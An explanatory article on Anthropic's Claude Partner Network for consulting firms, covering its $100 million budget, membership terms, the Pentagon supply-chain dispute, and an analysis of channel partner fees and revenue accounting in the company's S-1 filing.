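# The Claude Partner Network: Anthropic's $100 million program for firms that deploy Claude

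## What did Anthropic announce in March 2026?

The Claude Partner Network is a free membership program for firms that help businesses use Claude, the family of AI models made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. Anthropic launched it on March 12, 2026, the second day of its first Partner Summit, in Carlsbad, California. The company committed an initial $100 million to the program for that year and said it expected to spend more over time, but did not name a sum.

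Former staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its AI model, Claude, reads and writes text and computer code. People can talk to Claude directly, and businesses can build it into their own software to sort incoming mail or draft replies to customers, for example. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, a tool that writes and changes programs with little supervision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an Indian television channel that month that the company is "primarily an enterprise company", meaning that its main customers are large organizations.

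The launch had six parts, which Anthropic set out in its announcement:

- A "significant proportion" of the $100 million goes directly to partners, to pay for training, selling, joint marketing and work that makes customers' installations succeed.
- Anthropic would enlarge its partner-facing staff fivefold, adding engineers who join partners on live deals and architects who help plan the harder installations.
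- Partners could take the first Claude certification exam, Claude Certified Architect, Foundations, from the day of the launch, with others to follow later in the year.
- An online portal gives members Anthropic's training courses and the sales playbooks that its own staff use.
- Anthropic lists qualified partners in a directory where corporate buyers can look for a firm with experience of installing Claude.
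- A "starter kit" helps partners with one common job, moving a client's aging programs onto newer foundations.

Membership is free. In March Anthropic opened it to "any organization that is bringing Claude to market", and its head of partnerships, Steve Corfield, spoke of "any firm, at any scale". A consultant working alone could have read that as an invitation, but would not qualify under the current criteria. On its application page, *Join the Claude Partner Network*, Anthropic now asks for a registered business with ten or more employees, in a region it supports, that offers customers consulting, implementation or managed services (running a system on the customer's behalf). It directs firms that build their own products on Claude to its ordinary developer service instead.

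On October 2, 2026, Anthropic announced another $100 million program, the Claude Frontier Academy, which aims to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027. The Academy is separate from the Partner Network and has its own budget in Anthropic's announcements.

### How a partner program works

A company that sells business software (the vendor) can rarely install it for every customer using only its own staff. Each large customer has its own old systems to connect, rules to satisfy and employees to retrain, so vendors recruit outside firms to do the work. The vendor trains and tests the firm's people on the product, lends them engineers and may help pay for finding customers. The firm brings in business that the vendor's own salespeople might never have reached, and charges its clients for the installation. The industry calls these firms collectively the channel.

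According to the trade publication Channel Dive, the program built on alliances that Anthropic had already made with large consulting and technology services firms. Cognizant and Deloitte signed up as partners in 2025, and Accenture formed a joint business group with Anthropic that December. In February 2026, Infosys built Claude and Claude Code into its platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over several steps.

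Under these alliances, Accenture undertook to train 30,000 of its professionals on Claude. Cognizant opened access to Claude across its workforce of roughly 350,000, but that figure doesn't show how many of them can install it for a client. In March, smaller firms without the weight to negotiate their own alliances became able to apply for training and support on published terms. Anthropic sets those terms, and members accept its *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, which also binds them to the company's program guide and policies.

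### The company that sells Claude and the firm that installs it

Anthropic uses "partner" for two kinds of business that do very different work, and most figures about its partners make sense only if the reader knows which kind they describe.

The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power over the internet and resell Claude to the customers who rent it. In March Anthropic described Claude as the only leading model available from all three. Clients hire Accenture, Infosys and the other consulting firms to work out where Claude could be useful, connect it to the clients' systems and keep it running.

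Suppose an insurance company that already keeps its records on Amazon's computers wants Claude to read incoming claims and summarize them for its staff. The simplest way to buy Claude is through its existing Amazon account, which adds the charges to its monthly Amazon bill. If those charges come to $100,000 in a month, Amazon collects the money, keeps a share as its fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic counts the full $100,000 as revenue and Amazon's share as a sales and marketing expense. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains this accounting treatment.

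But the insurer still has no working system. Its claims software is thirty years old, and nobody on its staff has connected an AI model to other software. It hires Infosys, which spends four months linking Claude to the claims software, checking the summaries against real files and teaching the claims staff what to watch for. Infosys sends its own invoice for, say, $500,000. That pays for people's time under a contract between the insurer and Infosys, and is separate from the price of Claude. The insurer calls Amazon if the Amazon bill looks wrong, and Infosys if the summaries leave out half the medical reports because of the way the connection was built. When the project ends, the Infosys invoices stop, but the Amazon charges continue for as long as the staff use the system.

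The Claude Partner Network is for firms in Infosys's position here. A customer can also buy Claude directly from Anthropic and have its own engineers install it, without either kind of partner.

Anthropic earns much of its revenue through cloud companies. On October 26, 2026, it filed its S-1, the registration statement that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. The filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Cloud marketplaces accounted for 48 percent of that revenue, up from 11 percent in all of 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That makes about $7.8 billion. The percentage is based on where customers bought Claude, regardless of who set it up, so this sum can't be credited to the consulting firms. They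 may well have installed some of what the cloud companies sold, as in the insurer's case.

### Steve Corfield and his team

Corfield is Anthropic's head of global business development and partnerships. He joined in November 2025, about four months before the program opened, according to *Anthropic Pours $100 Million Into Claude Partner Network In Channel Push*, a report by the trade magazine CRN, which interviewed him for the launch. Before that, he spent nearly eleven years at Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and sales, and ran its global alliances and channels for about the last three. He had earlier sold consulting and support services for Microsoft in Britain.

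The people around Corfield have similar careers. Phil Samenuk, whom Anthropic hired in February 2026 as head of partnerships, had spent about fifteen years at Salesforce, rising from a junior sales job to lead its alliances and channel revenue. Michelle Tan, head of partner success since November 2025, ran the partner program at Asana, which makes software for organizing work. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, came in August 2025 from ServiceNow, another business software company, and had earlier spent eight years at Salesforce. Corfield told CRN that he was looking for people "with very diverse muscle", but three of these four had worked at Salesforce, and the senior hires had fairly similar backgrounds. Their experience was relevant, because business software companies have sold through outside firms for decades and these hires had run such programs at a much larger scale than Anthropic's.

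Recruiting from that industry was somewhat awkward because, shortly before the summit, new features in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, had frightened investors into selling shares in established software companies. The investors feared that AI would replace those companies' products. Corfield responded that AI would amplify good existing software. He pointed to Anthropic's deepening ties with Salesforce and Microsoft, and said he did not want the two sides to be "at loggerheads".

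Anthropic was growing fast at the time. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $380 billion and reported annualized revenue of $14 billion. Annualized revenue, or run-rate revenue, projects the pace of recent sales over a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than the revenue from the past twelve months. More than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year on an annualized basis, and the number spending more than $100,000 had grown sevenfold in a year.

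### The dispute with the Pentagon

The launch also came during a dispute with the US government. On March 4, eight days earlier, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that lets it exclude a supplier from defense work on national security grounds. No American company had received the label before. The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network* notes that the government had historically reserved it for foreign adversaries. The dispute was over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused to authorize, in its contract, the use of Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for lethal autonomous warfare, according to the case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On March 9, Anthropic filed two cases, one of them directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, and asked that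 court for an emergency stay.

A consulting firm thinking of joining the network had reason to worry about whether it could keep installing Claude for its clients. Corfield said the designation was narrow and didn't affect most customers. "Our partners are still showing up as they were before," Corfield told CRN. "For us, outside of the DoD stuff, it's very much business as usual." Amodei had said much the same on March 5, explaining that the label stopped customers from using Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the Pentagon. A bank with no such contracts could keep using Claude, and the firm advising it could keep installing it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft confirmed that they would still offer Claude for work outside defense.

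He was speaking to an audience he wanted to reassure, while Anthropic was arguing in its court filings that the designation put hundreds of millions to billions of dollars of revenue at risk. Both statements can be true, since a company that size could lose hundreds of millions without most of its customers being affected, but the filings were more alarming. The "DoD stuff" also mattered to some partners. CRN counted Leidos, a large defense contractor, among the firms in Anthropic's partner ecosystem.

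The courts have since split. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down one version of the designation, finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on the use of AI (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On September 25 the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. That case involved a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, so the California ruling did not settle it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing national security work that the department considered authorized. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government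 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Two weeks before the ruling, the department was already fast-tracking a migration to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Anthropic asked the Washington court on October 13 to reconsider, and a bipartisan group of 17 former officials filed a brief in support, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". As of November 20, the court had not said whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it probably would, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

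The rest of the government has kept buying Claude. On October 27 Anthropic announced a wider agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, giving government customers a 40 percent discount on Claude. Corfield's description of the designation's reach is still accurate, because the restriction applies only to defense work. But partners with military clients are in a worse position than in March, when Anthropic could hope for a quick stay. They have to keep Claude out of their military contracts unless the full court overturns the September ruling or the Pentagon changes its mind.

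## Why does Anthropic rely on consulting firms to deploy Claude?

Anthropic relies on consulting firms because turning a trial of Claude into daily use takes months of installation work, and Anthropic has too few people to do that for thousands of customers. Its revenue comes from subscriptions and from metered use, which is billed by how much text Claude reads and writes, so a business that keeps using Claude in its daily work brings in much more than one that stops after a trial.

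### What a working installation is worth to Anthropic

The insurance company in the earlier example would pay $100,000 a month for Claude, or $1.2 million a year, once the system read all its claims. A trial on one claim in a hundred would bring in about $1,000 a month, and nothing after it ended. The insurer pays Infosys the $500,000 to install the full system, so Anthropic earns the larger amount without funding the installation.

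Anthropic earns most of its revenue from large customers. According to the research firm Sacra, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 30, 2026. Together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, an average of roughly $230 each. Sacra also put Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now paid, as a group, about nine times as much.

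Wider use matters even more as newer models do the same job for less. Rijo (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5. If an insurer paying $100,000 a month saved that much on every claim, its bill would fall to $60,000, and Anthropic would have to find other work for Claude to make up the difference. Customers can also cut back when they like. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

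### The work that follows a successful demonstration

The insurer has to connect Claude to its claims software and train its staff. Its security team also has to decide which records Claude may read and who may see its answers. Lawyers check whether the company can send medical reports to an outside model, and managers decide who is responsible if a summary leaves out a diagnosis.

When Anthropic (2026) announced its agreement with Infosys, Amodei said there was "a big gap" between a successful demonstration and a system that a company in a regulated industry can use, and that closing it took knowledge of the industry. In *Anthropic's Corfield On AI Skills, Partner Growth, Enterprise Adoption*, Millward (2026) quotes Tony Olzak, chief technology officer of the consulting firm Trace3, as saying there are "a million problems" between a prototype and a system in production. Trace3 makes money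 by solving those problems, so Olzak is probably exaggerating somewhat.

Cognizant (2026) reports a few results from its own client work. It delivered a customer portal for a manufacturer within six months. For a biopharmaceutical company, it built a system that reads contracts, which helped cut review time by up to 40 percent and extracted information with accuracy above 88 percent. At 88 percent, about one item in eight would be wrong. Someone has to design a way to catch those errors, and people at the client have to do the checking.

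Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to Rijo's report on the S-1. If each of its 11,900 largest customers needed one project that took four people four months, the work would occupy nearly 15,900 people for a year, three times Anthropic's staff. This overstates the need, since some of these customers are software companies with capable engineers of their own. But even a third of that work would occupy every Anthropic employee for a year, leaving no one to build Claude.

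Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, made the same point when the company announced its own services firm, saying that demand from large companies was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model". In August, Corfield told CRN that the industry would need "millions of people trained" and that this workforce "barely exists today".

The consulting firms also already have the customers. Deloitte says it serves nearly 90 percent of the Fortune Global 500, the world's largest companies by revenue. A firm that has spent years on a client's systems can start work sooner than a newcomer. Paul Smith, Anthropic's commercial chief, said that business customers know what they want to do but are "all looking for advice" on how to do it, according to eWeek's *Cognizant Taps Anthropic's Claude to Power Enterprise AI*. Anthropic also sends customers to its partners. Val Henderson, who runs the consulting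 firm Caylent, said these referrals have increased, according to *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026).

### How many trials reach daily use?

Anthropic would need consulting firms less if most AI trials became working systems without outside help. The most often quoted failure rate, 95 percent, is a poor measure of how many trials reach production. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab.

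One problem is how success is defined. Fortune (2025), whose story did much to spread the number, wrote that about 5 percent of pilot programs achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". The researchers wrote that 5 percent of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value" and that the vast majority had no measurable effect on profit and loss, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025). A system can be in daily use and fail either test. The insurer's staff could run every claim through Claude for a year with no measurable effect on profits, and Anthropic would still collect $100,000 a month.

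The data are also thin. Virtualization Review (2025) reported that between January and June 2025 the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, held 52 structured interviews and gathered 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. Fortune instead reported 150 interviews and 350 survey responses. Five percent of 52 interviews is only two or three organizations. Outsiders can seldom tell from a public announcement how a project affected profits. NANDA also develops protocols for AI agents, so it might benefit from a finding that current methods fail. Fortune (2025) raised that possibility in a second article but saw no indication that the group had skewed its results.

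*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, draws on a survey of about 500 decision-makers at US companies. Once a company had committed to exploring an AI product, 47 percent of deals went into production, compared with 25 percent for ordinary subscription software. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and has reason to favor a high figure. The survey also leaves out casual experiments that never became a possible purchase, and it covers ready-made products that need little installation.

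Even by Menlo's figures, more than half of the AI deals stalled, so the premise behind the partner network holds up reasonably well. But the survey doesn't support the idea that AI is unusually hard to get into production, since ordinary software did worse.

Anthropic's own evidence from 2026 is less specific. In June, the company wrote in *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) that "almost every large enterprise" was moving AI into production but that many had found a successful pilot was not enough. It gave no failure rate. The 900 percent retention figure shows that, as a group, existing customers greatly increased their spending. It doesn't show how many gave up, because a few very large accounts can outweigh hundreds that stopped spending. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months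 of the year.

Some AI products spread through companies without consultants. Tully and colleagues estimated that 27 percent of spending on AI applications began with individual users adopting a product, nearly four times the share for traditional software. Cursor, a programming tool, reached $200 million in revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large companies. Anthropic is also strongest in programming, and a programmer can start using Claude Code without anyone rebuilding the company's claims software.

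Consulting firms matter most for work outside programming, such as reading claims and contracts. Anthropic still earns fairly little from the office staff who do this work. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code each bring in less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo.

### The agreements that came before the network

The large figures that came with Anthropic's earlier agreements with the big consulting firms measure different things. Some count employees who have access to Claude but may never open it, and others count employees who have finished a course but may never install Claude for a client.

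| Firm and date of agreement | Access to Claude | Training | Number of people using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte, October 2025 | More than 470,000 people | 15,000 to be certified | Not given |
| Cognizant, November 2025 | Up to 350,000 employees | No target in the announcement; more than 30,000 trained by July 2026 | Not given |
| Accenture, December 2025 | Claude Code for tens of thousands of developers | About 30,000 to be trained | Not given |
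| Infosys, February 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Many more Cognizant employees have access to Claude than have completed training on it. Anthropic's *Cognizant will make Claude available to 350,000 employees* gives the number as "up to" 350,000 in its text, but not in its headline. By June 2026, Anthropic described the rollout to roughly 350,000 people as complete. A month later, Cognizant counted just over 30,000 who had completed Claude training, fewer than one in eleven. Cognizant expects that number to grow toward its full workforce but set no date.

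In *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network*, Anthropic called the agreement its largest business deployment so far. Two months later, Amodei called the Accenture deployment, in which tens of thousands of developers would use Claude Code, "our largest ever deployment". Both claims can be right only if Anthropic was counting people with access to Claude at Deloitte and something closer to actual users at Accenture.

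Deloitte's 2025 agreement with Anthropic set a target of certifying 15,000 people. The firm had already expected to train more than 15,000 under an earlier alliance, made when Claude 3 was Anthropic's current model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Deloitte and Anthropic Form Alliance to Help Enterprises Across Industries Deploy AI*. Adding the two figures would probably count many of the same people twice.

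Accenture went furthest in organizing itself around Claude. Its joint business group with Anthropic has its own teams and sales plans, and the 30,000 trainees were to include engineers who work inside clients' organizations. The two companies also designed a service to help corporate technology chiefs measure whether Claude Code was making their programmers more productive. Accenture's 30,000 was a training target, although CRN's report on the March launch listed it alongside Cognizant's 350,000 as the number of employees each firm had pledged to give access.

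The Infosys agreement included no headcount. Infosys planned Claude-based agents for telecommunications companies, banks and manufacturers, among others. Amodei said Infosys developers were already using Claude Code but did not say how many.

### Did Anthropic's market share rise from 24 to 40 percent?

Anthropic also wrote in the Accenture announcement that its "enterprise market share" had grown from 24 to 40 percent, and CRN repeated the claim in March. A footnote cites the same Menlo Ventures report but doesn't mention that Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Menlo's report marks Anthropic's name with an asterisk.

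Menlo's 40 percent is an estimate of Anthropic's share of business spending on language models, and it covers only spending through an API, the connection that lets a company's software send work to a model. Respondents reported how much of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo then weighted the answers by the size of each business and compared the results with published financial figures. The 24 percent comes from Menlo's report a year earlier, which Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted on his blog. In 2025 Menlo put OpenAI at 27 percent and Google at 21 percent.

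The estimate looks a little high compared with Anthropic's accounts. Menlo valued business spending on these connections at $12.5 billion for 2025, and 40 percent of that is $5 billion. Anthropic's total revenue that year was $4.585 billion, including subscriptions and sales to consumers. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Anthropic was growing fast and Menlo published in December, when Anthropic's share was probably above its average for the year. Menlo's estimate of the market may also be too large. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) found that published estimates of business spending on AI differ roughly fortyfold, partly because they measure different things.

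Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das et al., 2025), based on a survey of 150 technical leaders, had already named Anthropic the market leader in July 2025. Both surveys come from the same investor, so the earlier one adds little independent support. Anthropic very probably gained ground on OpenAI in 2025, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

### The same firms install rival models

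OpenAI and Google want the consulting firms' help too. A week before the Anthropic agreement, Accenture announced one with OpenAI to train hundreds of thousands of its technology workers on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). On those figures, OpenAI's agreement covered several times as many people as Anthropic's, which covered 30,000.

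Cognizant trains its staff on several companies' products at once. It has promised 5,000 certified engineers and 10,000 certified business staff, out of 40,000 people in its Frontier program. Cognizant said the companies behind the models would certify them directly, and named Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, a programming agent, along with Claude and GitHub Copilot. The 40,000 therefore can't all count as Claude specialists. Trace3, which is much smaller, also presents its range of suppliers as an advantage, and Olzak's formula for success was "Anthropic plus plus plus".

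A consulting firm has good reason to work with several AI suppliers. Its clients may already have a contract with OpenAI or Google, and the best model for a job can change within months. The firm can charge for installing whichever model the client picks, but Anthropic earns money only if the client picks Claude. Anthropic's free training and loaned engineers give consultants a reason to learn Claude well enough to recommend it.

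Even then, a client may not keep using Claude. Cognizant is building Claude into its own engineering platforms under what it calls an "open, model-agnostic strategy", which leaves room for other companies' models. A client on such a platform could switch to a competitor's model without repeating the whole installation, and Anthropic would lose its metered revenue from that client.

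## What does the $100 million pay for, and how large is it?

Anthropic committed the $100 million to training partners' staff, helping them sell, marketing Claude jointly with them, and helping their customers deploy Claude successfully. The sum is small for Anthropic, which took in that much revenue about every 27 hours in the first half of 2026. Haranas reported in October that Anthropic had also spent $2.7 billion on "channel partners" in those six months, but most of that money probably went to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

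### The stated uses

The uses CRN listed at the launch included "sales enablement" (giving a firm's salespeople the knowledge and material to sell Claude) and market development (finding new customers for it). Co-marketing covers campaigns and events that Anthropic and a partner run together. Some of the money was also for "customer deployment success", so a partner might get help with an installation after winning the client. Seven months later, Anthropic's S-1 listed only "partner training, technical certification, and joint market development".

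Anthropic also told partners in March that they would be "eligible for investment". This probably means money for training, selling and installing, since every use Anthropic listed is one of those costs, rather than the purchase of shares in partners. Northeast Herald's *anthropic launches 100m claude partner network to accelerate enterprise ai adoption* reports that Corfield spoke of "co-investment opportunities", which suggests that partners would often put up part of the money.

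A "significant proportion" going directly to partners could be 30 percent or 80 percent. Neither CRN's launch report nor Haranas's article on the S-1 gives a split between the uses or a total for what Anthropic had spent by the autumn, so outsiders can't tell from them how much partners have received.

Software vendors usually pay this kind of money as reimbursement. For example, a consulting firm might send a vendor its plan for a $40,000 event for insurance executives, and the vendor might agree in advance to cover half. After the event, the firm submits the invoices and proof that the event took place, and the vendor pays it $20,000. Some vendors instead credit each partner with a small percentage of its recent sales, to spend on approved marketing. For installations, a vendor may pay part of the cost of a proof of concept or let the client use the product free for a few weeks.

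Anthropic didn't say at the launch whether it would refund partners' costs, pay them in advance or give them free use of Claude. Refunds favor firms that can pay first and wait to be repaid. A firm of twelve people might not hold an event if it had to advance $40,000. Free use would cost Anthropic only the computing, but the company could count it toward the $100 million at full price.

### Support in kind

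Partners also get non-cash support, including portal courses from Anthropic Academy (the company's training program), sales playbooks, and documents for joint marketing. Anthropic had to pay to produce these materials, but sharing them with one more firm costs almost nothing, so it can offer them to every member without using up much of its budget.

The starter kit for aging programs, called Code Modernization, also helps partners clear technical debt, the shortcuts and outdated parts that make a program risky to change. It suits programs like the insurer's thirty-year-old claims software. A partner could use Claude Code to work out what the old program does, rewrite it a piece at a time and test each piece against the original. Anthropic described this as one of the jobs that large companies ask for most. The work also brings Anthropic revenue, because reading and rewriting a large program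 uses a lot of Claude. Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, with more than half coming from enterprise use.

The fivefold increase in partner-facing staff is the expensive part of the support. A consulting firm still trying to win the insurer's business could bring one of Anthropic's engineers to explain how Claude handles medical reports. Partners outside the United States also get sales support suited to their markets.

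CRN's report doesn't give the team's starting size, so a fivefold increase could mean growing from 20 people to 100, or from 100 to 500. By September 30, 2026, more than 4,000 organizations had certified staff. A team of 500 would have about one person for every eight of those organizations, and a team of 100 about one for every 40. The passage on the network that Haranas quotes from the S-1 gives the number of certified people at partner firms but not the size of Anthropic's own partner team. Without a starting number or a current one, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has kept the pledge.

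It is also unclear whether these employees' pay counts toward the $100 million. In March Anthropic said the money would provide "dedicated technical support," among other things, which suggests it might, but the list in the S-1 omits technical support.

The answer could greatly change what the commitment is worth to partners. According to Rijo, Anthropic's stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, for about 5,300 employees. That is about $415,000 per employee for six months, on top of salary. At that rate, a year's stock for 120 additional partner staff would cost about $100 million. Partner staff probably receive less stock than AI researchers, but even at a third of the company average, stock for those 120 people would use a third of the $100 million.

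### How far does $100 million go?

The $100 million would come to about $2,400 for each of the roughly 42,000 firms registered with the network, $25,000 for each of the 4,000 organizations with certified staff, or about $670 for each of the 150,000 certified practitioners. These averages only show the scale, because Anthropic doesn't divide the money equally and some of it never goes directly to partners.

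In the earlier example, Infosys charged the insurer $500,000. If the job took four consultants four months, the insurer paid about $31,000 for each month of a consultant's time, or about $1,500 per working day. At that rate, an average share of $25,000 would pay for one consultant for less than a month. The $670 per practitioner would cover less than half a day away from paying clients, and preparing for an exam probably takes longer. So partners probably bear most of the cost of training their people, even though Anthropic's courses are free.

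The payments are almost certainly uneven. Caylent, a consulting firm, has more than 1,300 Claude certifications, while the average organization with certified staff has about 38 certified people. A firm like Caylent can plan more joint campaigns and bring Anthropic more customers than a firm with two certified employees, so it has a stronger case for funding.

The commitment is tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, and the network's budget for the whole year equals 0.6 percent of that six-month total. Anthropic's marketing and advertising expenses rose by $273 million over the same six months, nearly three times the network's budget.

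The sum looked larger in March, though. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, and its sales, marketing and partnerships expenses were $568 million. At least $341 million of those expenses were fees to channel partners, mostly the cloud companies' share of sales. That left at most $227 million for everything else in the category, so another $100 million for partners was a substantial addition.

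Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.555 billion, two and a half times its revenue for all of 2025. In its October S-1, Anthropic still described the commitment as "an initial $100 million", although by then it had promised another $100 million for the Claude Frontier Academy.

### The "$2.7 billion spent on channel partners"

Anthropic spent between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion on fees to channel partners in the first half of 2026. In the S-1 passage that Haranas's article quotes, Anthropic wrote that its sales, marketing and partnerships expenses had grown mainly because of "a $2.7 billion increase in fees paid to channel partners" compared with the first half of 2025. The article's headline mistakenly gives that increase as the total. The whole category cost only $120 million in the first half of 2025, so the fees in that period can't have added more than that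 to the 2026 total.

| Period | Sales, marketing and partnerships expenses | Rise in channel partner fees from a year earlier | Rise in marketing and advertising from a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full year 2025 | $568 million | $341 million | $170 million |
| First half of 2026 | $3.17 billion | $2.7 billion | $273 million |

The article's summary also gives the growth in the fees as 2,540 percent, but that is the growth of the whole category, which rose from $120 million to $3.17 billion. That is an increase of about $3.05 billion, although the article puts it at $3.2 billion.

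After these figures, Haranas quotes Caylent's chief executive, Val Henderson, as saying of Anthropic and her firm that "we're investing in each other". Henderson didn't say how much Caylent had received, and Anthropic didn't answer CRN's request for details of the spending. A reader could still easily conclude from the quote's placement that consulting firms like Caylent had received the $2.7 billion.

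### What the cloud companies keep

Amazon and Google received nearly all the channel partner fees in 2025. Reuters obtained a confidential version of the filing in September 2026 and calculated that the two companies kept about $351 million on $2.16 billion of Claude sales, or 16 cents per dollar, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of the Reuters report. Those sales made up 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the year.

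The S-1 figures support this. Channel partner fees rose by $341 million in 2025. They were at most $43 million in 2024, the cost of the whole sales, marketing and partnerships category, so they totaled between $341 million and $384 million in 2025. If Reuters is right about the $351 million, the two cloud companies received at least 91 percent of the fees. The technology publication The Information studied Anthropic's forecasts in February and expected a similar amount, about $360 million, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*.

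On the insurer's monthly bill of $100,000, Amazon would keep about $16,000 at the 2025 rate. Anthropic counts the full $100,000 as revenue, which accountants call gross booking. Under the alternative, net booking, it would record about $84,000 of revenue and no expense for Amazon's fee. Its profit would be the same either way.

Accounting rules allow gross booking when the seller is the "principal" in a sale, meaning it controls the service and is responsible for providing it. Anthropic says it is the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service. It also signs contracts with these customers directly "while paying a fee to each CSP" (cloud service provider), according to the S-1, as quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told its investors and employees that the method inflated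 Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Futurum Group expected the US securities regulator to examine the question closely.

*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that Anthropic kept gross booking in its public S-1. If all the channel partner fees in the first half of 2026 went to cloud companies, net booking would have reduced Anthropic's revenue for the period from $16.3 billion to about $13.5 billion. The $693 million operating loss for the period would not have changed.

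The word "spent" is therefore a little misleading for these fees, because they grow whenever customers buy more Claude through a cloud company. Anthropic didn't set aside $2.7 billion for partners, as it might with the $100 million. The cloud company also often receives the customer's money before Anthropic does. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60 percent of it.

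### Why did the fees grow faster than sales?

Growth in cloud sales explains less than half of the fees in the first half of 2026. If cloud companies had again handled 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue, their sales would have been about $7.7 billion, and at 16 cents per dollar they would have kept about $1.2 billion. The actual fees were at least $2.7 billion, which leaves roughly $1.5 billion unexplained. A shift toward cloud sales can't account for that gap, because the cloud share rose only to 48 percent, according to EconoTimes.

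If cloud companies received all the fees, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar, more than twice the 2025 rate. The rate could have risen without any change in their contracts. PYMNTS reported that people familiar with Anthropic's finances told The Information that Amazon had received about half of the gross profit on Claude sales made through it, meaning the revenue left after Anthropic pays to run Claude on Amazon's servers. When running Claude gets cheaper, gross profit rises, and Amazon's half rises with it.

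Suppose that in 2025 the insurer paid $100,000 a month for Claude, and running Claude for it cost $68,000. The gross profit would be $32,000, and Amazon would keep half, or $16,000. If better chips and more efficient models then cut the running cost to $30,000 while the insurer's bill stayed the same, the gross profit would be $70,000 and Amazon's fee would more than double to $35,000.

Anthropic's spending on computing and related infrastructure did fall relative to its revenue, from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent of revenue a year later, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. That spending probably includes a lot of computing for developing new models, so it overstates the cost of serving customers. For the cloud companies' half of the gross profit to reach 35 cents per dollar of revenue, serving customers would have to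 cost about 30 cents. That would be a little over half of Anthropic's computing expense, which is plausible.

A sentence in the S-1 also suggests profit sharing. Anthropic warned that its sales, marketing and partnerships expenses, as a share of revenue, could change with "the cost to deliver our intelligence service". A share of gross profit would depend on what it costs to run Claude, unlike a flat 16 percent commission.

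In the same sentence, Anthropic mentioned changes in the terms of its distribution agreements, so the cloud companies may also have negotiated a larger share. The account of profit sharing covers only Amazon, and Google and Microsoft may have different terms. Anthropic seems to have underestimated the increase. According to The Information, it expected to pay cloud companies $1.9 billion as their cut of 2026 sales, about 10 percent of its projected revenue. In the first half of the year, channel partner fees were about 17 percent of revenue.

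Consulting firms could have received some of the unexplained $1.5 billion, since Anthropic's term "channel partners" includes them and the passages Haranas quotes don't divide the fees by type of partner. But the network had been open for less than four months when the half-year ended. Even if Anthropic had spent the entire $100 million by then and booked it all as channel partner fees, that would explain only about 7 percent of the gap. Consulting firms could account for the rest only if Anthropic had paid them about $1.4 billion outside the program it was advertising as its commitment to partners. Higher cloud fees are a much more likely explanation, though only a breakdown from Anthropic could settle the question.

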